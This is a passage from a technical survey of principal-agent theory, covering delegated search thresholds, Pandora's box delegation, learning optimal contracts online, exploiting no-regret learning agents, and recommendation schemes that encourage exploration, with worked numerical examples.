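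If the principal cares only about her own payoff, she should be stricter with projects that benefit the agent more, because he would choose them over a wider range of alternatives. In one example, a project's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and his gain anything from 0 to 1. If he has two projects on average, she should allow a project that brings him 0.5 only if it is worth at least 0.20 to her, and one that brings him 1 only if it is worth at least 0.33. If he has ten on average, these minimums rise to 0.56 and 0.71.

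A regulator who counts profits and consumer benefits equally should be more lenient. With the same distributions and an average of four possible mergers, her best rule is to allow exactly the mergers that don't hurt consumers.

The same reasoning suggests that a chief executive should reject some investments that would return more than the cost of capital. A 1995 survey by Poterba and Summers found that American firms set hurdle rates well above that cost. Guo and Shmaya offer a similar explanation for this, but firms could also set high hurdles because they expect managers to exaggerate.

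The advice can reverse if the agent has to look for projects at his own expense. Suppose a search costs him 1. With probability 0.2 he finds a project worth 10 to the principal and 2 to him, and with probability 0.3 he finds one that loses her 1 and gives him 4. If she permits only the good project, he expects to gain 0.4 and doesn't search. If she permits both, he expects 1.6, which is enough to compensate him for searching, and she gains 1.7 on average. Armstrong and Vickers prove that when the agent can keep searching and neither side minds waiting, the best rule accepts a smaller benefit to the principal from projects that benefit the agent more.

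All these rules require the principal to commit to them. When the agent reports that he has found nothing acceptable, the principal is tempted to ask what else he has. If he expects her to ask, he will hold back the projects she wanted.

### Why a simple threshold secures half

Armstrong and Vickers' best rule depends on the distributions of both sides' payoffs. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a much simpler rule, under which the principal accepts any option worth at least a set amount to her. The agent examines a known number of independently drawn options and offers her one. They prove that a suitable threshold always gives her, on average, at least half of what she would get by choosing the best of those options herself, whatever the agent's preferences.

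The proof relies on a result about gambling called a prophet inequality. A gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each one for good. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the best. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets at least half as much as the prophet on average.

The agent offers his favourite among the finds that pass the principal's threshold. The gambler would take the same one if the prizes came in order from the agent's favourite to his least favourite. Because the gambler's guarantee holds for any order, the principal's guarantee holds whatever the agent prefers.

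The guarantee itself takes only a few steps. Set the threshold t so that the best find exceeds it half the time.

- The best find can't be worth more than t plus the sum of all the amounts by which individual finds exceed t. The first-best value is therefore at most t + S, where S is the average of that sum.
- Under the threshold rule, something passes half the time, and the principal then gets at least t. This contributes t/2.
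- She also gets the excess over t of whatever the agent offers. When a find passes, there is at least an even chance that all the others fail, in which case he has to offer that one. This contributes at least S/2.

Together these come to at least (t + S)/2, or half the first best. (If a find can be worth exactly t, she may have to choose carefully whether to accept it.)

Consider an agent with two finds, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal, and suppose his tastes are the exact opposite of hers. He always offers the worst find that she will accept. If she could search directly, she would get the better of the two, which is worth 0.667 on average. With a threshold t, she gets

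1/3 + t − t² − t³/3.

| Threshold | Neither find passes | One passes | Both pass | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 0.491 |
| 0.414 | 17% | 49% | 34% | 0.552 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.501 |
| 0.707 | 50% | 41% | 9% | 0.423 |

The best threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and it yields about 0.552, which is 83% of what direct search would bring. The proof uses a threshold of 0.707, which yields only 0.423, still well above half of what direct search would bring. If the agent's tastes were unrelated to the principal's instead of opposed, the best threshold would be 1/3 and would yield 0.593.

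In general, the principal can't be guaranteed more than half of what direct search would bring her. Suppose the agent has one find that is certainly worth 1 to her and another that is worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and he always prefers to offer the first. She gets 1 if she accepts the first find and 1 on average if she refuses it, while direct search would bring her 1.99 on average. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the guarantee rises to 63% if the principal's and agent's payoffs are unrelated and vary continuously. If she can also see what he gains from his proposal, and he has many finds, the guarantee rises to about 74.5%. She then demands more from finds that benefit him more, as Armstrong and Vickers' principal does.

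The principal must know how many options the agent examined to set the simple threshold, but doesn't need to know the agent's preferences. The threshold is therefore poorly suited to an agent who can secretly stop searching.

### When each inspection costs the agent something

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider a version of Pandora's box problem in which each box holds either one known prize or nothing. They subtract the agent's opening costs from the principal's payoff too, and assume that each box is worth opening for the agent. The principal can still secure half of the first best, but her rule has to depend on the box's reservation index as well as the prize.

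If the principal accepts both prizes, the unpaid agent in the earlier example opens A and stops. If she accepts only boxes with an index above 4, the agent opens B. When the opening costs also count against her, she averages 4 under either rule, which is 59% of the first-best surplus.

Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) prove in *Delegated Pandora's Box* that the guarantee disappears when a box can hold different prizes. The principal can rule out a whole box if it holds only one kind of prize. But when a box can hold either a prize she wants or one the agent wants, the agent's only reason to open it may be the hope of finding his own.

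Suppose an agent can open up to ten boxes for a principal, at a cost to him of 1 each. Each box has a 10% chance of holding a prize worth 100 to her and 0.5 to him. Otherwise it holds a prize worth 2 to him and nothing to her. If she searched herself at the same cost, she would open boxes until she found a 100 or had opened all ten, and would make 58.6 on average. If she accepts only the 100s from the agent, he opens nothing, because he expects to gain only 0.05 from a box that costs him 1. If she accepts everything, he usually takes the prize worth 2 to him from the first box. Her best rule is to accept the 100 from any box, but the other prize from only one particular box. He then opens that box, which gives her a 10% chance of the 100, or 10 on average.

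The loss from delegating the search grows with the number of boxes. With a hundred boxes, each with a 1% chance of a prize worth 1,000 to her, she would still get 10 from the agent, compared with 571 from searching the boxes herself. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* calls this loss the delegation gap.

Reimbursing the agent for his search can close the gap in this example. If the principal pays him 1 for each box he opens and accepts only the 100s, he opens boxes until he finds a 100, and she gets the full 58.6. She isn't paying for results, but she must be able to see which boxes he has opened, perhaps from a recruiter's interview records or a laboratory's logs.

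Full reimbursement can hurt the principal, because an agent who spends her money may keep looking for something he likes better. Bechtel and colleagues show that a principal who always bears all the costs can't be guaranteed any fixed fraction of the first best, unless opening boxes also costs somewhat less under delegation. She can secure a fixed fraction if she can choose a different split of the cost for each box. For example, she can pay most of the cost of promising boxes and leave him to pay for the rest. The result also covers principals who keep several prizes, within certain limits on which prizes can be kept together.

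### When the principal has no odds to work with

The thresholds described so far depend on how likely different finds are. A university hiring in an unfamiliar field may not know this. Guo and Shmaya therefore look for the rule that minimizes the principal's worst-case regret. Her regret is the payoff from her favourite of the projects the agent has, minus the payoff she gets. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

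A rule that approves or rejects each project outright can't guarantee the principal a regret below 1/2. Consider a project worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal. If she would approve it, he will propose it even when he also has one worth 1 to her. If she would reject it, it may be the only one he has. She loses 1/2 in either case. Approving every project worth at least 1/2 to her keeps her regret to at most 1/2.

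The principal can sometimes do better by approving weaker proposals only with some probability. Suppose every project is worth at least 0.5 to the agent. The best rule approves any project worth at least 2/3 to the principal, and approves any other project with probability 0.5 divided by its value to the agent. The agent then expects exactly 0.5 from each weaker project and at least 0.5 from any project worth 2/3 or more to her, so he has no reason to hide the better ones. If he has only weaker projects, he is willing to propose whichever is best for her. Her regret is never more than 1/3.

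Letting the agent propose more than one project helps further. Suppose he has one project worth 1 to him and 1/2 to the principal, and another worth nothing to him and 1 to her. She approves his favourite half the time if he proposes it alone, and picks each project half the time if he proposes both. He does equally well either way, so he is willing to show her both. Her regret is then 1/4 instead of 1/2.

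| Rule | Worst-case regret if the agent's gain can be 0 | If his gain is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One proposal, approved with some probability | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Several proposals, one chosen with some probability | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Two proposals, the project the agent would have put forward alone and the principal's favourite, are enough to reach the figures in the last row. Guo and Shmaya note that search committees for business school deans usually put forward several finalists, though committees may have other reasons to do this.

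The weak point of these rules is the lottery. Armstrong and Vickers doubt that a principal could commit to one in practice, because she would sometimes have to reject at random a project she wants. Guo and Shmaya reply in effect that something similar happens in academic hiring, where departments never know whether the university will approve a candidate who is good but not outstanding.

Randomness also helps in Holmström's setting when the principal doesn't know the odds. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent who always wants to spend a fixed amount more than the principal does. Suppose the right amount is between 0 and 100 and the agent wants 50 more. If the principal leaves him free, her loss is 2,500. If she fixes the amount at 50, her loss can also reach 2,500, and no other rule without randomness has a smaller worst-case loss.

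The best random rule lowers the worst average loss to about 1,665. The agent can always choose a default of 40.8, but never an amount between 40.8 and 59.2. This gap excludes the amounts closer to 50 than the default, because an agent who should spend nothing would like to spend 50 and would choose any of them over the default. The principal may also allow a range of amounts above the gap, drawing its lower and upper ends at random. He and colleagues compare the rule to a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer but approves a much higher range for an exceptional candidate.

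### A deadline that moves with success

When exploration takes time, the principal can also limit how long it lasts. The agents in the earlier learning models had to be paid to keep going. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies an agent who wants to go on for too long. He might get more credit for a success than the principal does, or he might not bear the full cost of the resources. He also starts out knowing more than the principal about the project's prospects. The principal can see what he does and when he succeeds, but she can't pay him.

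The agent faces the earlier bandit problem, with a safe option and a risky one. Both sides would choose the risky option if they knew it was good and the safe one if they knew it was bad, so they disagree only about how long to persist. If a bad project never succeeds, Guo shows that each side would like to stop when the believed probability that the project is good falls to

r / (r + (λ + r)η),

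where r is the discount rate, λ is the success rate of a good project, and η is the net gain from a good project as a multiple of the safe return.

Suppose r and λ are both 0.2 a year. A good project is worth twice as much as the safe option to the principal and three times as much as the safe option to the agent, so η is 1 for her and 2 for him. She would stop at a belief of 1/3 and he would stop at 1/5. She considers his initial belief equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%. Her best rule is to let him do as he likes for 6.1 years and make him switch to the safe option if he has had no success by then.

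| Agent's initial belief | Years the principal would want without a success | Years the agent would want | Years under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 60% | 5.5 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 7.7 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 13.9 | 6.1 |

Agents who start with a belief between 20% and 63% explore for longer than the principal would like, and those who start above 63% stop too soon. She can't fix this by giving optimists more time or pessimists less, because pessimists would then claim to be optimists.

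The rule amounts to a cutoff in beliefs, and the principal can apply it without knowing what the agent thinks. She imagines an agent who starts out believing that the project has a 46% chance of being good, and she updates that belief as results come in. When it falls to 20%, she ends the real agent's freedom. Without a success, this takes 6.1 years. A success proves that the project is good, so it removes the deadline.

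If bad projects can also succeed now and then, each success only extends the deadline. For example, suppose a good project succeeds three times a decade on average and a bad one once. A success triples the odds that the project is good, and the odds return to their previous level after 5.5 years without another success, so each success extends the deadline by 5.5 years.

Guo proves that the rule is time-consistent, meaning the principal never wants to change it later. In the example, agents whose initial belief was below 46% have given up by the deadline. Those still working started between 46% and 80%, or 63% on average. After 6.1 years without a success, an initial belief of 63% has fallen to 1/3, the level at which the principal wants to stop. Her estimate is higher than that before the deadline, so she doesn't want to stop the agent early. By contrast, the principal in Hörner and Samuelson's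 model wanted to promise to stop but could not be trusted to keep that promise.

### When the agent would rather give up

A company that tests a drug at its own expense may stop sooner than its regulator would like. An approval rule sets how much evidence the company needs. The regulator can keep the company testing by lowering this standard after bad results, but she has to promise this in advance.

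Suppose a drug works with probability 1/2. A trial succeeds with probability 3/4 if the drug works and 1/4 if it doesn't. Each trial costs the company 1, and approval is worth 8 to it. The public gains 10 from approval if the drug works and loses 20 if it doesn't.

If the regulator approves the drug once successes outnumber failures by two, the drug works with probability 90% when approved. The company runs the first trial but gives up if it fails, because approval would now take too many more successes. The public gains 2.69 on average. If the regulator instead promises that a lead of one success will be enough after a failed first trial, the company continues after that failure. A drug approved with a lead of one works with probability 75%, which still makes approval worthwhile, and the public's average gain rises to 2.98.

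Under this rule, a company with one success and one failure needs one more success if the failure came first, but two more if the success came first. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a cutoff based only on beliefs would require the same number of further successes. The rule is also not time-consistent. Once a company that failed at first has one more success than failures, approval is worth 2.5 to the public, while insisting on a lead of two would be worth 5.4. But if the company had expected the regulator to insist, it would have quit after the first failure.

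Another problem arises when the agent learns in private and the principal decides when to invest. Suppose a project is good with probability 1/2. A good project is worth 2 to each side, while a bad one costs the agent 1 and the principal 3. Without more information, the agent would want to invest and the principal would not. If the principal invests as soon as the agent reports good news, an impatient agent will report it immediately, whether or not he has any.

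She can instead refuse to invest for a year, and then go ahead unless he reports bad news. He will report it, because a bad project would hurt him too. If he has a 60% chance of learning the truth by then, she invests in a bad project only 20% of the time and gains 0.4 on average, before allowing for the delay. But if he learns in the first month that the project is good, she still makes him wait eleven more.

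## What if the principal and the agent are both still learning?

The best fixed share for boxes A and B is 0.378, but a principal who doesn't know their costs and chances can't calculate it. If she hires often enough, she can learn a good contract by offering different ones and observing the results. Liu's principal, who planned for the worst case, also learned from one agent to the next, but she could see what each agent had done. A principal who sees only results has noisier evidence.

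Regret measures how much the principal loses while learning. It is what she would have earned by using the best fixed contract, chosen with hindsight, in every round, minus what she actually earned. If the best share is 0.378 but she offers 0.2 for the first 100 rounds before switching to 0.378 for the next 900, she loses 1.91 in each of the first 100. Her regret is then 191, or about 0.19 per round over all 1,000 rounds. Her average loss shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

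### Learning the best share

In the simplest case, a new agent arrives in each round, knows his own costs and chances of success, and does whatever pays him best under the contract. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan introduced this problem in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014), for online platforms where a client pays strangers for small tasks and adds a bonus for good work. They treated it as a bandit problem in which each possible contract is one option.

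There are infinitely many contracts, so the client can't try them all. Ho and colleagues' algorithm first divides the possible payments into large regions, then splits the promising ones more finely as results come in. They measured regret against the best contract on a given list, such as all contracts that pay in whole cents, because they could not say in general how much the client might lose by ignoring the contracts in between.

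That loss is easy to limit for a fixed share. Suppose the principal tries only multiples of 0.05 on boxes A and B. She earns 5.70 instead of 5.91 with a share of 0.40, which is slightly too high. If she offers 0.35, which is slightly too low, the agent opens only A and she earns 3.25.

A larger share never leads the agent to a plan with a smaller expected prize, so if the principal offers ε too much, she gives away at most an extra ε of the prize. If she offers slightly too little, he may switch to a much worse plan. She therefore loses little by choosing from a grid of shares, because the grid always has a share just above the best one.

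Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) use this property in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* to find how fast regret must grow. Let all prizes lie between 0 and 1, and the grid have steps of ε.

- The best share on the grid may be up to ε above the best share overall. Over T rounds this costs at most εT.
- The grid has about 1/ε shares, so each could get about εT trials. The average result of that many trials is accurate to about 1/√(εT), and mistakes of this size cost about √(T/ε) over T rounds.

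A finer grid lowers the first cost and raises the second. They are equal when ε is T^(−1/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the principal would use steps of 0.01 and lose about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. She can try some shares more often than others. The standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each share by adding an allowance for uncertainty to its average result so far, then picks the share with the highest score.

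No algorithm can improve on the two-thirds power in general, because the principal's profit might have a small peak of height ε in any one of about 1/ε places. She needs about 1/ε² trials to detect a peak of that size in one place, and so about 1/ε³ to check every place. She therefore needs eight times as many rounds to halve her average loss.

The difficulty is that the principal sees only one noisy result at a time. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, considers a music platform that runs a pilot with a sample of musicians and can work out how well every possible royalty rate would have done with that sample. About 1/ε² musicians are enough to find a rate within ε of the best, however many actions each musician can take. In the online problem, the principal learns only how each agent responds to the one share she offered him.

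### Why richer contracts take longer to learn

A principal who can set a separate payment for each result has more to gain, but she can no longer assume that paying more is safe. Suppose a client grades work as poor, fair or good. If she raises the payment for fair work, a freelancer who was aiming for good work may settle for fair.

Zhu and colleagues show that the principal still loses little if she moves away from the best contract in one direction, by giving the agent a small extra fraction of what she would otherwise keep from each result. But a grid has to contain a contract in almost exactly that direction from the best one, and this takes many more points when there are many payments to set.

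Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) show in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that the best achievable regret in this case is about T^(m/(m+1)), where m is the number of possible results, including failure. The last column of the table shows what this implies, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Possible results | Regret grows as | Rounds needed for an average loss of 0.1 |
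|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| 3 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 5 | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 10 | T^(10/11) | 100 billion |

With two results, the client has only one payment difference to learn, so the rate is the same as for a fixed share. Each further result adds another difference to learn. A client who splits "fair" into two grades may be able to write a better contract, but she will need far more rounds to find it.

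The method of Ai and colleagues relies on the fact that raising the payment for one result, while leaving the others alone, can't make that result less likely. They describe each contract by adding its payments to the probabilities of the results it produces. Contracts with close sums are close in both payments and behaviour, so a grid based on these sums misses little. A grid based on payments alone can miss a great deal, because a tiny change in pay may change what the agent does. They also report that the lower bound Zhu and colleagues gave for more than two results does not hold as stated, and prove a new one.

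These rates describe the worst case, in which the agent may have a huge number of actions. The problem is much easier if he can only work or shirk, and the principal knows how each affects the results but not how costly effort is to him. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, point out that any contract can then be described by one number, the highest cost of effort at which an agent will still work. Regret returns to T^(2/3), regardless of the number of possible results or the order in which agents with different costs arrive. If the hidden cost is always the same, regret falls to about √T. The principal narrows down the cost by trial and then settles on a slightly generous contract, because paying slightly too much is again safer than paying too little.

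Learning can also be hard when the task keeps changing. In *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the principal offers a share, sees which action the agent takes, and tries to learn how costs depend on a description of the task. If the agent can only accept or decline, regret grows as slowly as log log T, which is almost constant. With three actions, it can grow at least as fast as T^(1/4). In the hard case, one familiar action is so attractive that no share would make the agent choose the unfamiliar action at most of the costs that action might have. The principal therefore learns almost nothing about the unfamiliar action's cost from most offers.

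### Paying the agent to pick an option

Sometimes the principal can see what the agent chooses but does not know what he likes. For example, an online shop sees which product a customer buys and can offer a discount on any product. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a single agent who knows exactly what each option is worth to him. In each round, the principal offers a payment on one option, and the agent takes whichever option is then best for him. The principal has to learn both his preferences and her own average reward from each option.

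| Option | Worth to the agent | Average worth to the principal | Smallest sufficient payment | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The smallest payment that works is the difference between what the agent's favourite option is worth to him and what the option the principal wants is worth to him. He ends up with 0.9 in every row, the same as without her, and she keeps the rest. She therefore does best with the option worth the most to the two of them together, which here is option 2.

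The principal finds each payment by bisection. Suppose she offers the agent 0.5 to take option 2 and he accepts. She then offers 0.25 and 0.375, which he refuses, and 0.4375, which he accepts, so the payment she needs is between 0.375 and 0.4375. Each offer halves the range. If there are T = 1,000 rounds, ten offers per option are enough to find the payment to within 1/T. She then adds another 1/T so that he is not indifferent. She overpays by at most 2/T per round, or 2 in total.

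Once the principal knows the payments, she can run UCB or any other bandit algorithm on her reward from each option minus its payment. With K options, the search for the payments adds regret of about K log T, and the bandit algorithm adds about √(KT log T). If one option is clearly the best, total regret grows only with log T. She learns much faster this way than by learning a share from results, because the agent's answers contain no noise and she has only K options to compare.

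The method relies on the agent answering honestly. In the example, he could refuse option 2 whenever she offers less than 0.55. Each refusal would cost him less than 0.15, and he would need to refuse only a few times. She would conclude that option 2 requires a payment of 0.55 and would still prefer it, since it leaves her with 0.15. He would then gain 0.15 in every later round. Scheid and colleagues rule this out by assuming that he considers only the current round. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper with a coupon, but less so for a supplier who negotiates every month.

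Bisection also fails if different agents arrive and the principal can't tell them apart. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. Without payment, 40% of agents choose the worthless option and 60% choose the one worth 0.5. Both kinds have the same unknown payment threshold for switching to the option worth 1, somewhere between 0.70 and 0.71. If she pays exactly that amount, only the agents who would have chosen the worthless option switch, and she earns at least 0.416 on average. She earns 0.3 if she pays any less, because nobody switches, and at most 0.3 if she pays any more, because everyone does.

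The principal can't find the exact payment she needs, so her regret grows in proportion to T. Paying too much can also hurt her, because the payment draws in agents whose own choice was already good for her. The paper shows that her regret can fall to about √T if she knows how each kind of agent would respond to any payment, even if she doesn't know which kind will arrive next. If she doesn't know how they would respond, but agents respond gradually to payments, her regret is about T^(2/3).

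### When the agent's estimates drift

A shopper may not know what he likes until he has tried it. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025), the agent keeps an average of his past rewards from each option and chooses the option for which that average plus the offered payment is highest. The principal sees the agent's choices but not his rewards or averages. Like the agent of Scheid and colleagues, this agent considers only the current round, so he never refuses an offer to get a better one later.

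The payment the principal needs to offer now changes over time, and her own offers affect it. If the agent has tried an option four times with an average reward of 0.5, a reward of 1 on the fifth try raises the average to 0.6. After 99 tries with the same average, that reward would raise it only to 0.505. Paying him to try an option therefore makes his opinion of it more stable, while his opinion of a neglected option can still change sharply.

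Liu and Ratliff compare the principal with someone who knows the agent's current averages in every round and offers the best payment for that round, because no fixed set of payments is a sensible benchmark for an agent who is still learning. This benchmark takes the agent's averages as given, even though the principal's earlier offers helped shape them. Low regret therefore does not show that she taught him the right things.

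Their algorithm works in phases, each about four times as long as the last. The principal keeps a list of options that may still be the best and goes through the following steps in each phase:

- She pays the agent to try the rejected options a moderate number of times. One of them may be his favourite, and the payment for every other option depends on how much he likes his favourite. If she ignored the rejected options, his unstable opinion of one of them could spoil all her estimates.
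- She searches by bisection for the payment each remaining option needs. Whenever he refuses an offer, she repeats the last payment he accepted. If he now refuses that too, his averages have moved outside her range, and she ends the search.
- She adds a margin to each payment to cover later changes in his averages, and pays him to try each remaining option many times. The margin shrinks from phase to phase as the averages settle.
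- She drops the options that are worth too little to the two of them together.

She can do the last step without knowing his averages by getting him to make the comparison. Suppose her average is 0.7 for option 2 and 0.8 for option 3, while his are 0.5 and 0.2. She offers him her own average plus 1 for each option, so 1.7 for option 2 and 1.8 for option 3. He compares 2.2 with 2.0 and picks option 2, so she learns that it has the higher joint value. The extra 1 keeps him from choosing an option she has already rejected. In the algorithm, she also adds a small bonus to the option under test and drops that option only if he still prefers another. These offers are expensive, but she makes only one per remaining option in each phase.

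Ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less when T is large, the resulting regret is about √(KT), the same as for an agent who knows his preferences from the start.

The agent may also occasionally ignore the payments and try something at random. Liu and Ratliff allow this as long as the chance falls roughly as 1/√t by round t. A single random choice can ruin a bisection, so the principal repeats each search several times. At least one search is then very likely to be free of random choices, but she doesn't know which one. She sorts the payments she found and tries them from the lowest up, moving to the next when the agent refuses too often. She also repeats the test for dropping an option and goes with the majority of his answers.

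| The agent acts on | Random choices | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| True values | No | √(KT) |
| His own averages | No | √(KT) |
| True values | Yes | √(KT) |
| His own averages | Yes | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for the third row was about T^(11/12). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is more than 300,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Regret is higher in the last row because the principal must add a larger margin to her payments and spend more rounds on the rejected options. Liu and Ratliff leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the regret to √(KT).

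### Taking advantage of a learner

So far the principal has tried to keep up with an agent who learns, but she can also exploit him. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers a principal who knows all the costs and probabilities and an agent who uses a no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm ensures that, over time, he does about as well as if he had always taken the best single action. The paper focuses on a common type, called mean-based algorithms, which rarely pick an action that would have earned clearly less in total so far than another.

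In their example, a success is worth 1. The agent can choose no effort, which never succeeds; medium effort, which costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time; or high effort, which costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The best fixed share to give the agent is either 1/3, which gets medium effort, or 2/3, which gets high effort. Each earns the principal 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

The principal does better by offering just over 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the last 600. The table shows the approximate total each action would have earned the agent by different rounds.

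| Action | After 600 rounds | After 900 rounds | After 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium effort | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| High effort | 100 | −50 | −200 |

The agent makes a high effort for the first 600 rounds, which earns the principal 200. When the pay stops, high effort quickly falls behind, but medium effort still has the best record until the end. He therefore works unpaid at medium effort for another 600 rounds, which earns her 300 more. Her total of 500 is 25% more than the best fixed share would bring, so her regret against that share is −100.

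The agent earned 100 in the first half and lost it in the second. He still has no regret in the technical sense, because no single action would have earned him more than 0 over the whole period. Swap regret is a stricter test of whether he could have gained by replacing one action with another whenever he used it. He fails this test because he would have earned 100 more by replacing every medium effort with no effort. The principal can't beat the best fixed contract by changing the terms over time if the agent has no swap regret.

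Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, and prove that no other sequence of shares does better for the principal against a mean-based agent. The agent ends up with about what a fixed share equal to the average of her offers would have earned him, which in the example is 1/3. When that average is higher than the best fixed share, both sides gain, and the paper shows that both gains can be arbitrarily large.

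The principal must know when the relationship will end. If it ended after 600 rounds in the example, she would have 200, the same as from a fixed share. If it lasted 1,500 rounds, the agent would stop working after the first 1,200, and she would have 500, again no more than from a fixed share. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage she can guarantee shrinks towards zero as her uncertainty about the end grows, but never reaches it.

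### An agent who plans ahead

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent who plans perfectly for the future, unlike a mean-based agent, who looks only at the past. In reinforcement learning, each action affects both the immediate reward and the next situation, or state. Here the agent takes the actions and bears their costs, while the principal receives the rewards and pays him based on the next state. She sees his action afterwards but can't make his pay depend on it.

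Such an agent may accept a worse deal today to reach a state in which he will earn a rent. If one state will bring him a rent of 1 tomorrow and another none, he acts today as if the principal had promised him an extra 1 for reaching the first. She therefore works backwards from the last step. At each step she finds the cheapest payments that would get him to take each action, counting his future rents as part of his pay, and then picks the action that is best for her. Wu and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time when she knows the costs and probabilities.

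If the principal has to learn the chances but knows the agent's costs, her regret over T repetitions grows as about √T, under some technical conditions. If she doesn't know his costs either, the bound is about T^(2/3), but it only covers problems with a single step.

The proposed applications are mostly online platforms, such as a video site that shares revenue with creators because it can't order them to make a particular kind of video. Poiani and colleagues suggest paying a contractor to train a machine-learning model according to its measured accuracy, since the client can't see how much care went into the data. The guarantees in both papers assume that the agent always responds in the way that benefits him most, but people and trained systems may not.

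## Can a platform's rules do the work of a contract?

A restaurant review site can't sign a contract with every visitor, but it decides what each one sees. A marketplace decides which sellers to show first, and the organiser of a competition decides how to split the prize and whether to announce who has succeeded. These rules change what a participant can expect to gain from exploring, even though they offer no bonus for it. The platform or organiser is the principal here, and the users, workers or contestants are the agents.

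### Users who choose once

Each user picks an option once and leaves, so he has no reason to try one that looks worse just to help later users. Suppose a town has two new restaurants. A meal at A is worth either 0 or 1 to everyone, with equal probability. A meal at B is worth 1.2 to everyone with probability 1/3, and 0 otherwise. A's average is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, so the first diner goes to A. If he reports that it is worth 1, everyone after him goes there too, even though B is better with probability 1/3.

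Slivkins (2021) shows in *Exploration and Persuasion* that telling users everything creates a general risk that nobody ever tries the weaker-looking option, even when results are noisy. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the probability of this is at least the difference between the two options' initial averages.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry proposed a remedy in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), which began the study of how to encourage exploration through information alone. The platform hides past results from users and only recommends an option. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) credits them with finding the best policy for two options whose values do not vary from user to user, as in the restaurant example.

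Suppose only the site knows what the first diner found. It sends the second diner to B whenever A is worth 0, and also in a fraction x of the cases where A is worth 1. A diner who hears "go to B" can't tell which case he is in, so he puts the chance that A is worth 1 at x/(1 + x). He follows the advice as long as this is no more than 0.4, B's average. The site can therefore set x as high as 2/3. The second diner then tries B five times in six, compared with one time in two under full disclosure. Slivkins proves that no other way of informing him could get him to try B more often.

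The third diner is easier to persuade because B may already have turned out to be the better restaurant. The site can send him to B whenever B is still untried, so from the fourth diner on it can always identify the better restaurant.

| Diner | Average value under full disclosure | Average value under recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 4 and later | 0.70 | 0.73 |

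In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) regard such schemes as fair because nobody does worse on average than he would by ignoring the advice. But the second diner does no better either, whereas he would have averaged 0.70 if the site had shared its information with him.

In this example, the diners as a group are better off only from the twelfth diner on. The gain is larger if B has a small chance of a high value. If B is worth 4 with probability 0.1, its average is still 0.4, so the same recommendations work, and later diners average 0.85 instead of 0.70.

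Recommendations can't help if nothing the site might learn about A would make B look better. If A were worth either 0.45 or 0.55, a diner would prefer it to B whatever the site had found, so he would ignore any advice to choose B.

### Hiding exploration among good advice

When results are noisy, the platform needs many trials of each option. Mansour and colleagues show how to get these trials using any standard bandit algorithm. The platform lets the algorithm choose what to recommend to a random fraction of users, and recommends the option that looks best so far to everyone else. Users can't tell which group they are in, and the advice is good often enough that they follow it.

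In the restaurant example, the fraction can be as high as 40%, whatever the algorithm does. The worst algorithm for this purpose would recommend B only when A is worth 1, so the diner would lose 0.6 on average. Ordinary advice sends him to B only when A is worth 0, so he gains 0.4. If 40% of diners get the algorithm's recommendation and 60% get ordinary advice, the expected loss and gain are equal. The platform's advice improves as results come in, so a fraction that is low enough at the start remains low enough.

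Running the algorithm on only some of the users slows learning by at most a constant factor. Mansour and colleagues prove that regret still grows as about √T over T users, as it would if users did as they were told. But the constant can be enormous if users are almost certain that A is better, because the platform can then include only a few experiments among a great deal of ordinary advice.

### How many users does the first stage need?

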